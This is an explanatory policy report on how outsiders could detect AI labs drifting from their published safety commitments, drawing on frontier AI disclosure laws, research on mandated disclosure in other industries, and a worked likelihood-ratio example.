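# Which AI Lab Disclosures Would Reveal Drift from Stated Safety Commitments

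## What drift means and what AI labs publish

AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build general-purpose models that write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of the abilities that make these models useful could also help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and the labs also worry that models could escape human control. Since 2023 the leading labs have published promises about how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do when they find them. These promises were voluntary at first, but California made some of them enforceable in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

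A *commitment* is a published statement in which a lab binds itself to a practice, whether its wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". *Drift* occurs when a lab's conduct or priorities move away from its stated safety commitments, whether or not anyone intended it. The term here applies to companies, not to changes in a model's own values. A lab can drift because a release date moved forward, because the one person who cared about a test left, or because nobody reread the policy. To detect drift, an outsider needs a *baseline*, which is the commitment as it stood on a known date, and some evidence of what the lab did afterwards. Labs publish a good deal of both in three kinds of document.

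### The three documents

A *safety framework* is a lab's standing policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published one of the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its "AI Safety Levels" are modeled on the biosafety levels used in biology laboratories. A model with more dangerous capabilities is assigned a higher level, which requires stricter protection against theft and misuse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve a similar purpose. A lab's own staff write the framework, its leadership approves it, and the lab revises it as models develop beyond what it covers. Because the framework applies to every model the lab builds, it is the natural baseline for measuring drift.

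A *system card*, which some labs call a model card, covers one model or a few that a lab releases together. The lab's staff write it from their test results, and the lab normally publishes it on release day. For example, the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported that Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached a capability threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 as a precaution and kept Sonnet 4 at Level 2. Readers could compare the decision in the card with the rule in the policy.

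An *incident report* is an account of an event in which a model caused or nearly caused serious harm. In November 2025, Anthropic published one about a hacking campaign it had detected in September. Attackers that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly thirty organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic itself decided whether to publish the report, when, and in how much detail.

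Other incident reports go to a public authority on a legal deadline, and the public may never see them. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a reporting developer to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the lab's internal use of a model. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state will instead produce a yearly summary with anonymized, aggregated information.

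### Four kinds of drift

The easiest kind of drift to see is *rewriting*, in which the lab changes the text so that it requires less than before. For example, a lab might publish a framework saying that outside experts "will" test every new model before release, then change "will" to "may" a year later. Anyone who kept the first version can find the change in minutes.

In *reinterpretation*, a lab changes how it reads a commitment without changing the text. Frameworks contain many vague terms, and the law lets labs decide how to apply some of them. SB 53, for example, requires a new report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, but the developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough. A lab has drifted if it treats a month of extra training as substantial in spring but as routine maintenance in autumn. Outsiders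 can detect this only if they have a record of how the lab first applied the term.

A *breach* is a failure to do what the text requires on any fair reading, such as skipping a promised test or releasing a model before a promised safeguard is ready. In practice, the line between breach and reinterpretation is contested, because a lab accused of breach will often reply that its critics misread the commitment. The date the lab adopted its reading helps settle the dispute. If the lab stated or followed that reading from the start, it has not drifted. If it adopted a new reading before the disputed act, it has reinterpreted the commitment. If it first offered the reading in reply to criticism, the reading is a weak defense against the charge of breach.

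The last kind is *hollowing*. The lab can still meet every item in its written commitment, but the staff, computing power or time behind it shrink. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months previously. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. That may be right. Hollowing is hard to establish because fewer hours can mean less care or better tools, and readers can't tell which from a system card that only confirms testing took place.

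One kind of drift can lead to another. For example, a lab that is short of testers might miss a test, then say the test was always optional, then make it optional in the next version of its framework. In this case hollowing comes first and rewriting last. Because the lab's conduct changes before its public text does, an outsider who tracks only the wording of frameworks will notice the drift late, if at all.

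### When a changed text is not drift

Some thresholds are bad and ought to change, so not every loosened commitment counts as drift.

The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's rules for such models write that this threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed but may cover hundreds within a few years. They had drafted the rules on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under them, and they urged the Commission to use its powers to fix the problem, including by updating the threshold. Raising the threshold would make the text less strict but bring it closer to its purpose.

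A threshold can also miss risky models. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, point out that more efficient methods could produce riskier models below that line. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the study that preceded SB 53, advise policymakers to plan for changing threshold values and even for replacing the metric. Their advice is about legal thresholds, but labs' thresholds rest on the same immature science of measurement. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, and companies that sign the EU's code promise to keep theirs at the state of the art, so a lab that never revised its framework would be neglecting it.

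Whether a change to a safety commitment counts as drift depends on what the change permits and why the lab made it. A reviewer can first apply the old and new texts to the same model, preferably the one the lab is about to release. If the new text allows nothing that the old one forbade and drops nothing that the old one required, the edit is a clarification or a tightening and does not count as drift.

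If it does either, the next step is to examine the lab's reason. The change is adaptation if the lab offers evidence about the danger itself, outsiders can check that evidence, and the lab still guards against the harm the old text was meant to prevent. A loosening that fails any of these conditions should count as drift, unless the evidence exists but outsiders can't see it.

Under a hypothetical framework, a lab may not release any model that beats graduate students on a written virology quiz. The lab then discovers that quiz scores are a poor predictor of whether a model can help a novice do laboratory work. It replaces the quiz with a supervised trial in which novices attempt that work with and without the model, publishes the results, and keeps the ban for any model that gives real help. The new rule may allow the release of a model that the old rule would have blocked, but the change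 is still adaptation, because the lab has found a better measure of the same danger.

If the lab instead drops the quiz because a competitor has released a similar model, that is drift, because the competitor's release is no evidence that the quiz measured the wrong thing. The drift may be defensible, since the lab can argue that holding back alone protects nobody once the capability is on sale elsewhere. But that is an argument that the commitment was unwise. Even if the lab is right, it has still moved away from what it promised.

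A lab that revises a threshold in the week one of its models crosses it has an obvious motive, so it should offer better evidence for the change than if it had revised the threshold long before any model came near it, when it had little to gain. The timing alone does not show that the change was unjustified, because a lab may learn that a test is bad only when a model passes it.

The test's weak point is that the lab holds most of the evidence. SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. If the passage that would justify the change is redacted, an outsider should record the case as undecided.

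### What the law requires in December 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that the law does not prescribe which standards or methods a company must put in its framework, but requires the company to follow the ones it chooses. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and colleagues describe this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims.

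New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of the wording of California's SB 53, with small differences. For example, a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while SB 53 omits that phrase. An amendment cut New York's fines from $10 million and $30 million, the figures in older accounts, to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows the same template and mainly adds mandatory independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

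In all three states, the framework duties apply to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of such models must also report incidents, but in California and New York only large developers can be fined for failing to report them.

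In the EU, a company that signs the voluntary Code of Practice gains a recognized way of meeting binding duties under the AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The duties have applied since August 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission could begin enforcing them on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine, set out in the European Commission's *Article 101*, is for violations of the Act itself.

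| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 | Voluntary; AI Act duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| **Framework** | Public; yearly review | Public; yearly review | Public; yearly review | Full text to the EU's AI Office within 5 business days of approval; public summary only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
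| **Adherence** | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory from 2028 | Signatories carry out the framework and assess their adherence at least every 12 months |
| **Changes** | New text and justification within 30 days of a material change | Same as California | Same as California, once the framework duty begins | Changelog for every update: how, why, version number, date |
| **Incident reports** | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
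| **Imminent danger to life** | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same as California | Same as California | No separate deadline |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation (engrossed bill) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher (AI Act) |

In Illinois, incident reporting begins when the Act takes effect in January 2027, a year before any lab must publish or follow a framework under state law. The Act sets no later start date for the duty to publish a report with each new model, so that duty also appears to begin in 2027, though the parts of the report that summarize assessments under the framework make little sense before 2028. The fines in the Illinois column come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Act, which also made failure to obtain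 an audit punishable.

California also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. It must do this before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

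The duties cover the four kinds of drift very unevenly. The state laws cover breach most fully, because a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a fine. But they require the framework to address only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A promise about a chatbot's effect on teenagers, for example, falls outside that duty unless the lab chose to write it into the framework. Incident reporting also has a high threshold, and its meaning is disputed.

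Under SB 53, a lab may rewrite its safety framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification. The law does not define a "material modification" or set a standard for the justification, so the lab makes the first judgment on both. It also does not require the lab to keep the old version online. The EU code has stricter record-keeping rules and requires signatories to include a changelog with every update, but the changelog goes to the AI Office, and the public may receive only a summary.

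No state law requires a lab to disclose that it now interprets an existing sentence in its framework differently. The closest provision bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and a lab would defend a new interpretation on those grounds.

Hollowing gets the least attention. The state laws require labs to describe the internal governance practices that ensure the framework is carried out, but they set no minimum for staff, computing power or testing time. The EU code goes further. Signatories' management bodies must oversee whether the people responsible for risk have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, and signatories must record any failure to follow their framework, with the reasons. The code does not require them to publish information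 about either. From 2028, Illinois will require an outside auditor to assess each large lab's internal controls and the lab to publish the auditor's report with redactions, which may give the public a partial view.

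## When mandated disclosure has changed behaviour in other industries

The laws in California, New York and Illinois rest partly on the idea that a company will behave better if it has to publish facts about its conduct. American legislators have applied this idea to food since 1906 and to company finances since the 1930s, and researchers have measured the results in several industries. Most of them examined whether disclosure changed what companies did, rather than whether a reader could catch a company drifting from its commitments. The two questions are connected because a company has little reason to keep a document accurate, or to keep the promises in it, if nobody who matters to the company reads it.

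### The chain from publication to changed conduct

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes disclosure as a chain of events. A law requires a company to publish information. Users, who may be customers, investors, workers or officials, notice the information, understand it, and act differently because of it. The company then notices the change, works out why it happened, and responds. The chain can break at any step. For example, a cereal maker whose sales fall because shoppers are avoiding sugar may blame a rival's advertising.

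Disclosure can change behaviour without achieving its purpose. Congress wanted nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and other chronic illnesses, but a dieter can use the label to pick cookies that are low in calories and high in saturated fat. Fung and colleagues would say that the label had an effect on this shopper but was not effective, because it did not advance the purpose of the law.

Their main claim concerns *embeddedness*, or how far users factor disclosed information into decisions they already make, and how far companies factor users' reactions into theirs. Users factor information in when it helps them get something they want, reaches them when and where they are deciding, and comes in a form they understand. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions. A pollution figure in a government database does not reach home buyers when they need it, because real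 estate offices don't display it. Managers have to be able to see users' reactions and have a reason to care about them. Managers sometimes act before users react, as when American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures.

Fung and colleagues rated eight American disclosure systems, relying mostly on other researchers' studies.

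| System | What the public or users learn | Who used it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company financial reports** | Profits, losses and risks | Investors and analysts | Highly effective |
| **Los Angeles restaurant grades** | Result of the hygiene inspection | Diners | Highly effective |
| **Mortgage lending reports** | Loans by race, gender, income and area | Community groups and bank regulators | Highly effective |
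| **Nutrition labels** | Nutrients in packaged food | Some shoppers, often the better educated | Moderately effective |
| **Toxic release reports** | Pounds of each chemical released | Regulators, legislators and some environmental groups | Moderately effective |
| **Workplace chemical hazards** | Dangers and precautions | Employers more than workers | Moderately effective |
| **Hospital report cards** | Safety record of hospitals and doctors | Few patients | Ineffective |
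| **Notice of plant closings** | Closure, 60 days ahead | Workers with few other options | Ineffective |

These are judgments, and some rest on thin evidence. For example, lending to minority borrowers grew in the 1990s, but one study that Fung and colleagues cite attributes part of the growth to a strong economy and low interest rates.

Mortgage lending is nevertheless the closest match to AI labs. Borrowers did not choose a bank by its lending record, but community groups used the data to build public cases against particular banks, and regulators weighed it when deciding whether to let a bank merge with another. Few people choose a chatbot by reading its maker's safety framework, so pressure on a lab would also have to come from a small number of organized readers. However, none of the three state laws requires a lab to get an official's permission before it releases a model.

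### Comprehension: letter grades and data sheets

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county passed an ordinance that required restaurants to display their hygiene inspection results in the window, normally as an A, B or C. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used inspection records and confidential sales tax data to follow 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Under mandatory display, revenue rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores rose by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%. The paper also reported that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell 20%.

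The hospital figure made restaurant grading famous. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted grading, and that officials or commentators cited the figure in 61% of the debates the paper identified.

Later research does not support the figure. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added official counts of reported illnesses. The longer series includes one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which hit Southern California in the mid-1990s. Investigators linked it mainly to a single egg ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region. In Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by 41%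 in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues applied the original statistical model to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had just introduced grades, and found an effect of about the same size.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline is pronounced when they compare Los Angeles with central and northern California, but insignificant when they compare it with the rest of Southern California. The rejoinder *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* reports that adding just two earlier years of data leaves no evidence of an effect and shows that northern California was a poor comparison. The rejoinder is more convincing, because a study that starts in 1995 misses the peak of an outbreak in 1994.

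Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and offer no evidence against them. But Jin and Leslie relied on the fall in hospital admissions to show that kitchens had become cleaner, since inspectors may mark more generously when they know a grade will hang in the window. Without that fall, the higher scores could be due to more generous marking instead of cleaner kitchens.

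Inspectors may not grade reliably. *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies among inspectors in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group that Fung, Weil and Graham direct. Los Angeles also changed its inspection criteria in July 1997, before any restaurant had a grade to display. Jin and Leslie estimate that this change alone raised scores by about 8 points, nearly twice the effect of the grades.

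The lessons for AI are therefore limited. Customers respond to a simple signal when they can easily go elsewhere. A diner who sees a C can walk to the next restaurant, but a business that has built its product on one of a handful of AI models can't switch as easily. AI labs also have no equivalent of the county inspector. A lab writes its own system card, chooses most of the tests and can change them from one model to the next, so a better result may come from a safer model, an easier test or a more generous reading of the same answers.

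Readers can treat a missing document as a warning only if they know it should exist, as restaurant grading also illustrates. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections led to an online grade in Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants could decide whether to take part in grading. Fung and colleagues suggest that in the parts of Los Angeles County where displaying grade cards was voluntary, diners may have assumed that a restaurant without a card had not been inspected.

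A system card is more like a chemical safety data sheet than a letter grade. The sheet gives technical information about a substance's hazards, precautions and emergency procedures, and a rule dating from 1983 requires American employers to make it available to workers. Fung and colleagues collect several studies of how well these sheets inform workers. On average, workers understood about 60% of the contents. One team of researchers checked 150 sheets and found that only 11% were accurate on all four of health effects, first aid, protective measures and exposure limits.

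Yet the sheets did change some behavior, mostly among employers. In one survey, 30% of employers had switched to safer chemicals, and Fung and colleagues conclude that the system is better at helping chemical producers inform the companies that buy from them than at protecting workers. System cards may likewise be useful mostly to corporate customers and specialists, with very little direct use to the public.

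Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandated disclosure normally fails. Ho and colleagues quote them calling it a "spectacular failure". *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their argument that most people find the flood of disclosed information neither comprehensible nor useful. Federal home loan borrowers, for example, face 50 different disclosure forms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider once accepted restaurant grades as an example of successful simplification, but they later expressed doubt about the hospital figure, and Ho and colleagues have since given them good reason to doubt it.

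Their case is strong where a law expects ordinary people to read documents and make better everyday choices. It is weaker against safety frameworks, which could work with a few dozen competent readers, provided that someone with influence listens to them. But those readers need definite information. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) advises governments to look for another tool when no consensus metrics exist, when risks are hard to communicate clearly or when agencies lack the capacity to oversee the system. Labs do not yet agree on how to measure most dangerous capabilities, and readers' expertise cannot make up for that.

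### Embeddedness: old mine records in a new place

On April 5, 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a short provision in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. It required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to include their mines' safety citations in those reports. The federal mine safety agency had kept a public database of inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, so the provision changed only where people would come across the information. This makes it an unusually clean test of embeddedness.

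*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines whose owners file with the SEC with mines whose owners do not, before and after the change. Relative to the other mines, those with SEC-registered owners received about 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection and had 13% fewer injuries. In the coal mines, which had good data on output, productivity also fell, adding labor costs worth about 0.9% of revenue. A later version of the paper appeared in 2017 as *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*.

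The disaster itself, rather than the disclosure, may have made mine owners more careful, with public anger weighing most on large companies with shareholders. Christensen and colleagues tested this by looking at 2006, when another series of deaths led Congress to tighten the rules for all mines without changing financial reports. Mines with and without SEC-registered owners reacted alike. This makes anger a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Upper Big Branch killed twice as many people as the West Virginia accidents of 2006.

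Repeating public information in financial reports could matter because the agency's database listed mines one by one, so it took some work to find out how a whole company was doing. The financial reports gave company totals to people who already read them to decide which shares to hold. Owners also had to file a separate notice within four business days whenever an inspector issued an order for imminent danger. After such a notice, the company's shares lost 0.41% on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings in that quarter, with the largest reductions among funds that explicitly preferred socially responsible investment. The agency usually posted the inspection result on its website within 24 hours, so the information in the notice was often already public, but investors reacted more strongly to citations that appeared in both places.

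Placement mattered for restaurants too. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2020) worked with the city of San Francisco and Yelp, a review site many people use to choose where to eat. Their earlier summary of the paper reported that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert.

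The mining result depends on readers who have a decision to make and a company that cares what they decide, not on having many sellers. Both conditions hold in AI. Under current laws, however, safety frameworks are in roughly the same position as mine records before 2010. A lab publishes its framework on its website, but nobody has to read it before buying the lab's services, investing in the lab or insuring it. A rule that copied the mining provision would make a lab list its departures from its framework in a report that investors already read.

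Such a rule would probably have less effect on AI labs than on mines. Google DeepMind's conduct is only one of many things that affect the share price of its parent company, Alphabet, and a lab whose shares do not trade has no share price. The mining reports also listed citations, which are easy to count because each one is a government inspector's finding that a mine broke a particular rule. Nobody issues citations to AI labs, and most frameworks would need a lot of interpretation before anyone could count a lab's departures from them.

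### Intermediaries: press releases about unsafe workplaces

Most people will never look up an inspection record, but they may read about one in the local newspaper. An *intermediary*, such as a journalist, watchdog or rating body, reads disclosures and turns them into something others can use. The best evidence on the effects such publicity can have comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency.

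OSHA's regional offices used to decide largely for themselves when to publicize an inspection. In April 2009, for example, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 and described the violations, including a lack of standard guardrails, in a press release. The local newspaper ran the story the same day. The next month, OSHA's headquarters set a common policy that regional offices would issue a press release about any inspection that led to penalties above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions.

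*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the violations themselves. Workplaces penalized $39,000 and $41,000 are much alike, but OSHA would issue a press release only about the second. Johnson compared what happened next at other workplaces near each kind of workplace. A 2017 draft reported that a press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers, and to fewer serious accidents. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%, so a press release about a neighbor appears to have reduced violations more than an inspection would.

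The published paper estimates that one press release has the same effect as 210 additional inspections, up from at least 40 in the draft. The estimate changed so much between versions that the exact multiple deserves little weight, but either number implies that publicity took very little effort for what it achieved. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces in a year.

Employers seem to have responded to publicity because they feared that workers who read the news would make trouble for them. In the draft, Johnson found large improvements in areas where unions were strong and none where they were relatively weak, whether or not the workplace itself had a union. The American Economic Association warns in its summary of the study that the decline of unions and local newspapers may make press releases less effective.

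An older disclosure rule also suggests that press coverage matters. When American factories first had to report their toxic releases, the companies involved lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out, according to research that Fung and colleagues review. Companies whose pollution had also received media coverage lost $6.2 million. In a related study, 40 companies with heavy press coverage and the worst share-price reactions later cut their emissions by more than the 40 largest polluters did, so attention from the press and investors seems to have mattered more than how much a company polluted.

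AI labs have some of the same weak points. Skilled researchers are scarce and can leave for a rival, and the labs watch one another closely, so managers at every lab would soon hear of a scandal at one. But OSHA's press releases had more authority than most AI reporting because they described violations that a government inspector had found and penalized. Journalists and watchdogs who accuse a lab of breaking its framework often have only the lab's own documents or an unnamed source, and the lab can dispute their interpretation of either. The workers in Johnson's study were also protecting themselves from injury, whereas an employee who learns that an AI lab has skipped a test faces no special danger and may not feel strongly enough to act.

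Johnson compared thousands of workplaces on either side of an arbitrary cutoff. The handful of leading AI labs is too small a group for the same comparison, so evidence about how publicity affects them will have to come from individual cases.

### When disclosure makes conduct worse

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on heart surgery. A surgeon can lower a published death rate by operating better or by turning away the patients who are most likely to die. The states tried to adjust the death rates for how ill each patient was, but some physicians thought the adjustment inaccurate, and a surgeon who agreed had a reason to avoid the hardest cases. David Dranove and three co-authors studied the results in a 2003 paper. As Fung and colleagues summarize it, surgeons performed more operations on healthier patients after the report cards appeared, and more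 of the severe cases went to better hospitals. Ho and colleagues report the paper's overall conclusion that the report cards reduced social welfare because of the way hospitals selected patients.

This finding applies to AI labs almost unchanged, because it depends on how freely the discloser can choose its cases. Labs can choose many of their tests, much as surgeons could choose their patients. A lab that wants a system card without bad results can make the model safer or leave out the test it expects the model to fail. A reader who sees only the tests the lab ran can't tell which it did. Having few competitors doesn't prevent this, and the technical nature of the documents makes it easier to hide.

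Publishing a number can also lead companies to improve the number rather than reduce the harm it stands for. American factories had to report the weight of toxic chemicals they released, and the reported total fell by more than half between 1988 and 1999. But journalists treated pounds as a measure of danger and ran headlines about the "worst polluters", which gave managers a reason to cut whatever weighed most. Fung and colleagues add that some of the reported reductions came only from changes in how companies made their estimates, and that some companies may have replaced a listed chemical with an unlisted and more toxic one. Labs face a similar temptation when outsiders rank them by a single figure, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A lab can raise that share by training the model on the kinds of request in the test, without making it any less likely to help with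 dangerous requests that the test does not cover.

Admitting a conflict of interest can backfire in another way. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar. The volunteers saw the jar briefly and from a distance, but they received advice from people who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The advisers who were paid more for high guesses inflated their advice more when the volunteers knew about the conflict. Those volunteers discounted the advice, but by too little, and ended up worse off than volunteers who didn't know. One explanation is that advisers felt free to exaggerate once the volunteers had been warned.

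An AI lab gives a similar warning when it writes in a system card that its own staff ran the tests under commercial pressure. The parallel is loose because the volunteers were strangers playing for small sums, whereas professional readers of system cards deal with the same few labs repeatedly and can learn how much to discount what each one says. Still, the experiment is evidence against treating disclosure of a conflict of interest as a substitute for removing it.

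Companies can also disclose too much. Shen and colleagues point to sesame, which more American foods listed as an ingredient after the law began requiring labels to declare it as an allergen. A food maker is less likely to be penalised for declaring too much sesame than for declaring too little. A lab could protect itself in the same way by saying that it "cannot rule out" any danger for any model, and readers would soon learn to ignore the phrase. Such a warning is more informative when it comes with a burden for the company, as when Anthropic made a statement of this kind about Claude Opus 4 and also applied stricter safeguards to the model.

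### Three gaps in AI data transparency

Shen and colleagues apply this research to AI, but to training data rather than safety. Their main examples are the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. They identify three gaps between what such laws are meant to achieve and what they are likely to achieve. Their analysis draws mainly on legal texts and earlier research, so it is better evidence of where disclosure can fail than of how often it does.

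The *specification gap* is the difference between a law's purpose and the information it requires. For example, a summary stating that training data "includes personal information" doesn't let a person find out whether a company trained a model on their data. They would need to be able to submit a name or a document and learn whether it is in the dataset, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires this. Similarly, an auditor judging whether the data represents the population fairly needs a large random sample or the whole dataset, not just a list of sources.

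Safety disclosure has the same gap. The state laws do not require labs to report how many people tested each model, for how long, or with how much computing power, and a reader would need to know all of this to detect hollowing.

The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what a disclosure rule requires and what happens to companies that ignore it. Advocates often call for "nutrition facts" for AI, so Shen and colleagues looked at how nutrition labels work for food. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which both police food labels, later stopped random sampling to check them. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Both agencies employ many scientists, and vitamin content is much easier to measure than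 the contents of a training dataset.

AB 2013 is weaker still. It names no agency to enforce it, and penalties would probably come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that describes its data honestly may also give copyright holders evidence to sue. Shen and colleagues conclude that a rational developer may prefer to break the disclosure law.

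SB 53 does better, but its maximum fine for a single violation is still less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any large developer it covers. Labs also still have a reason to hide departures from their frameworks, because admitting one gives the state grounds to fine them.

The *impact gap* can remain even when an enforced law requires the right information, because readers may not understand the disclosures or may have no alternative to turn to. Most developers train their models on as much of the internet as they can get, so a customer who objects to the practice has almost nowhere else to go. Customers have a little more choice on safety, since the labs' frameworks differ, but a customer who leaves a lab because it has drifted has only a handful of others to consider, and they may have drifted too. Shen and colleagues therefore want disclosure rules to serve journalists, academics and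 nonprofits who can interpret the documents for everyone else, and they recommend a common format so that those readers can compare companies.

Companies may also comply without informing readers. A developer can list thousands of data sources in no useful order, or describe them all as "publicly available online content". A lab that weakens a threshold in its safety framework could similarly explain that it has "updated the policy to reflect best practice". SB 53 sets no standard for the justification, so a critic would find it hard to show that the lab had broken the law.

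## How to judge whether a disclosure could reveal drift

A lab can obey every disclosure law and still publish nothing that would help an outsider detect drift. To judge a document, the outsider can ask whether it would look different if the lab had drifted. For example, a lab that has kept its promises and one that has halved its testing will probably both write in their next system cards that they test their models thoroughly, so that statement doesn't help to tell them apart.

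### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians express this test as a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the lab has drifted, divided by the probability of seeing it if the lab has not. A ratio above 1 is evidence of drift, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way.

The reader combines the ratio with a *prior*, which is their estimate before they saw the evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

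odds of drift afterwards = odds of drift before × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% equals odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has drifted, so that out of 100 labs like it, 20 would have drifted. The lab then publishes a system card on release day. Suppose 95% of drifted labs and 90% of faithful ones would do this, because a careful lab is slightly more likely to delay the card while it finishes a test. Then 19 drifted labs and 72 faithful ones would publish on release day, so the card raises the reader's estimate only from 20% to 19 out of 91, or 21%.

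Suppose instead that the card lacks an assessment that the lab's own framework requires. Perhaps 60% of drifted labs would leave it out, and 20% of faithful labs would too, because they had published it elsewhere or withheld it for security. Out of 20 drifted labs and 80 faithful ones, 12 drifted labs and 16 faithful ones would leave it out, so 43% of the labs with this omission would have drifted.

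| Evidence | Probability if the lab has drifted | Probability if it has not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Card published on release day** | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| **Required assessment missing** | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| **Required assessment present** | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 11% |

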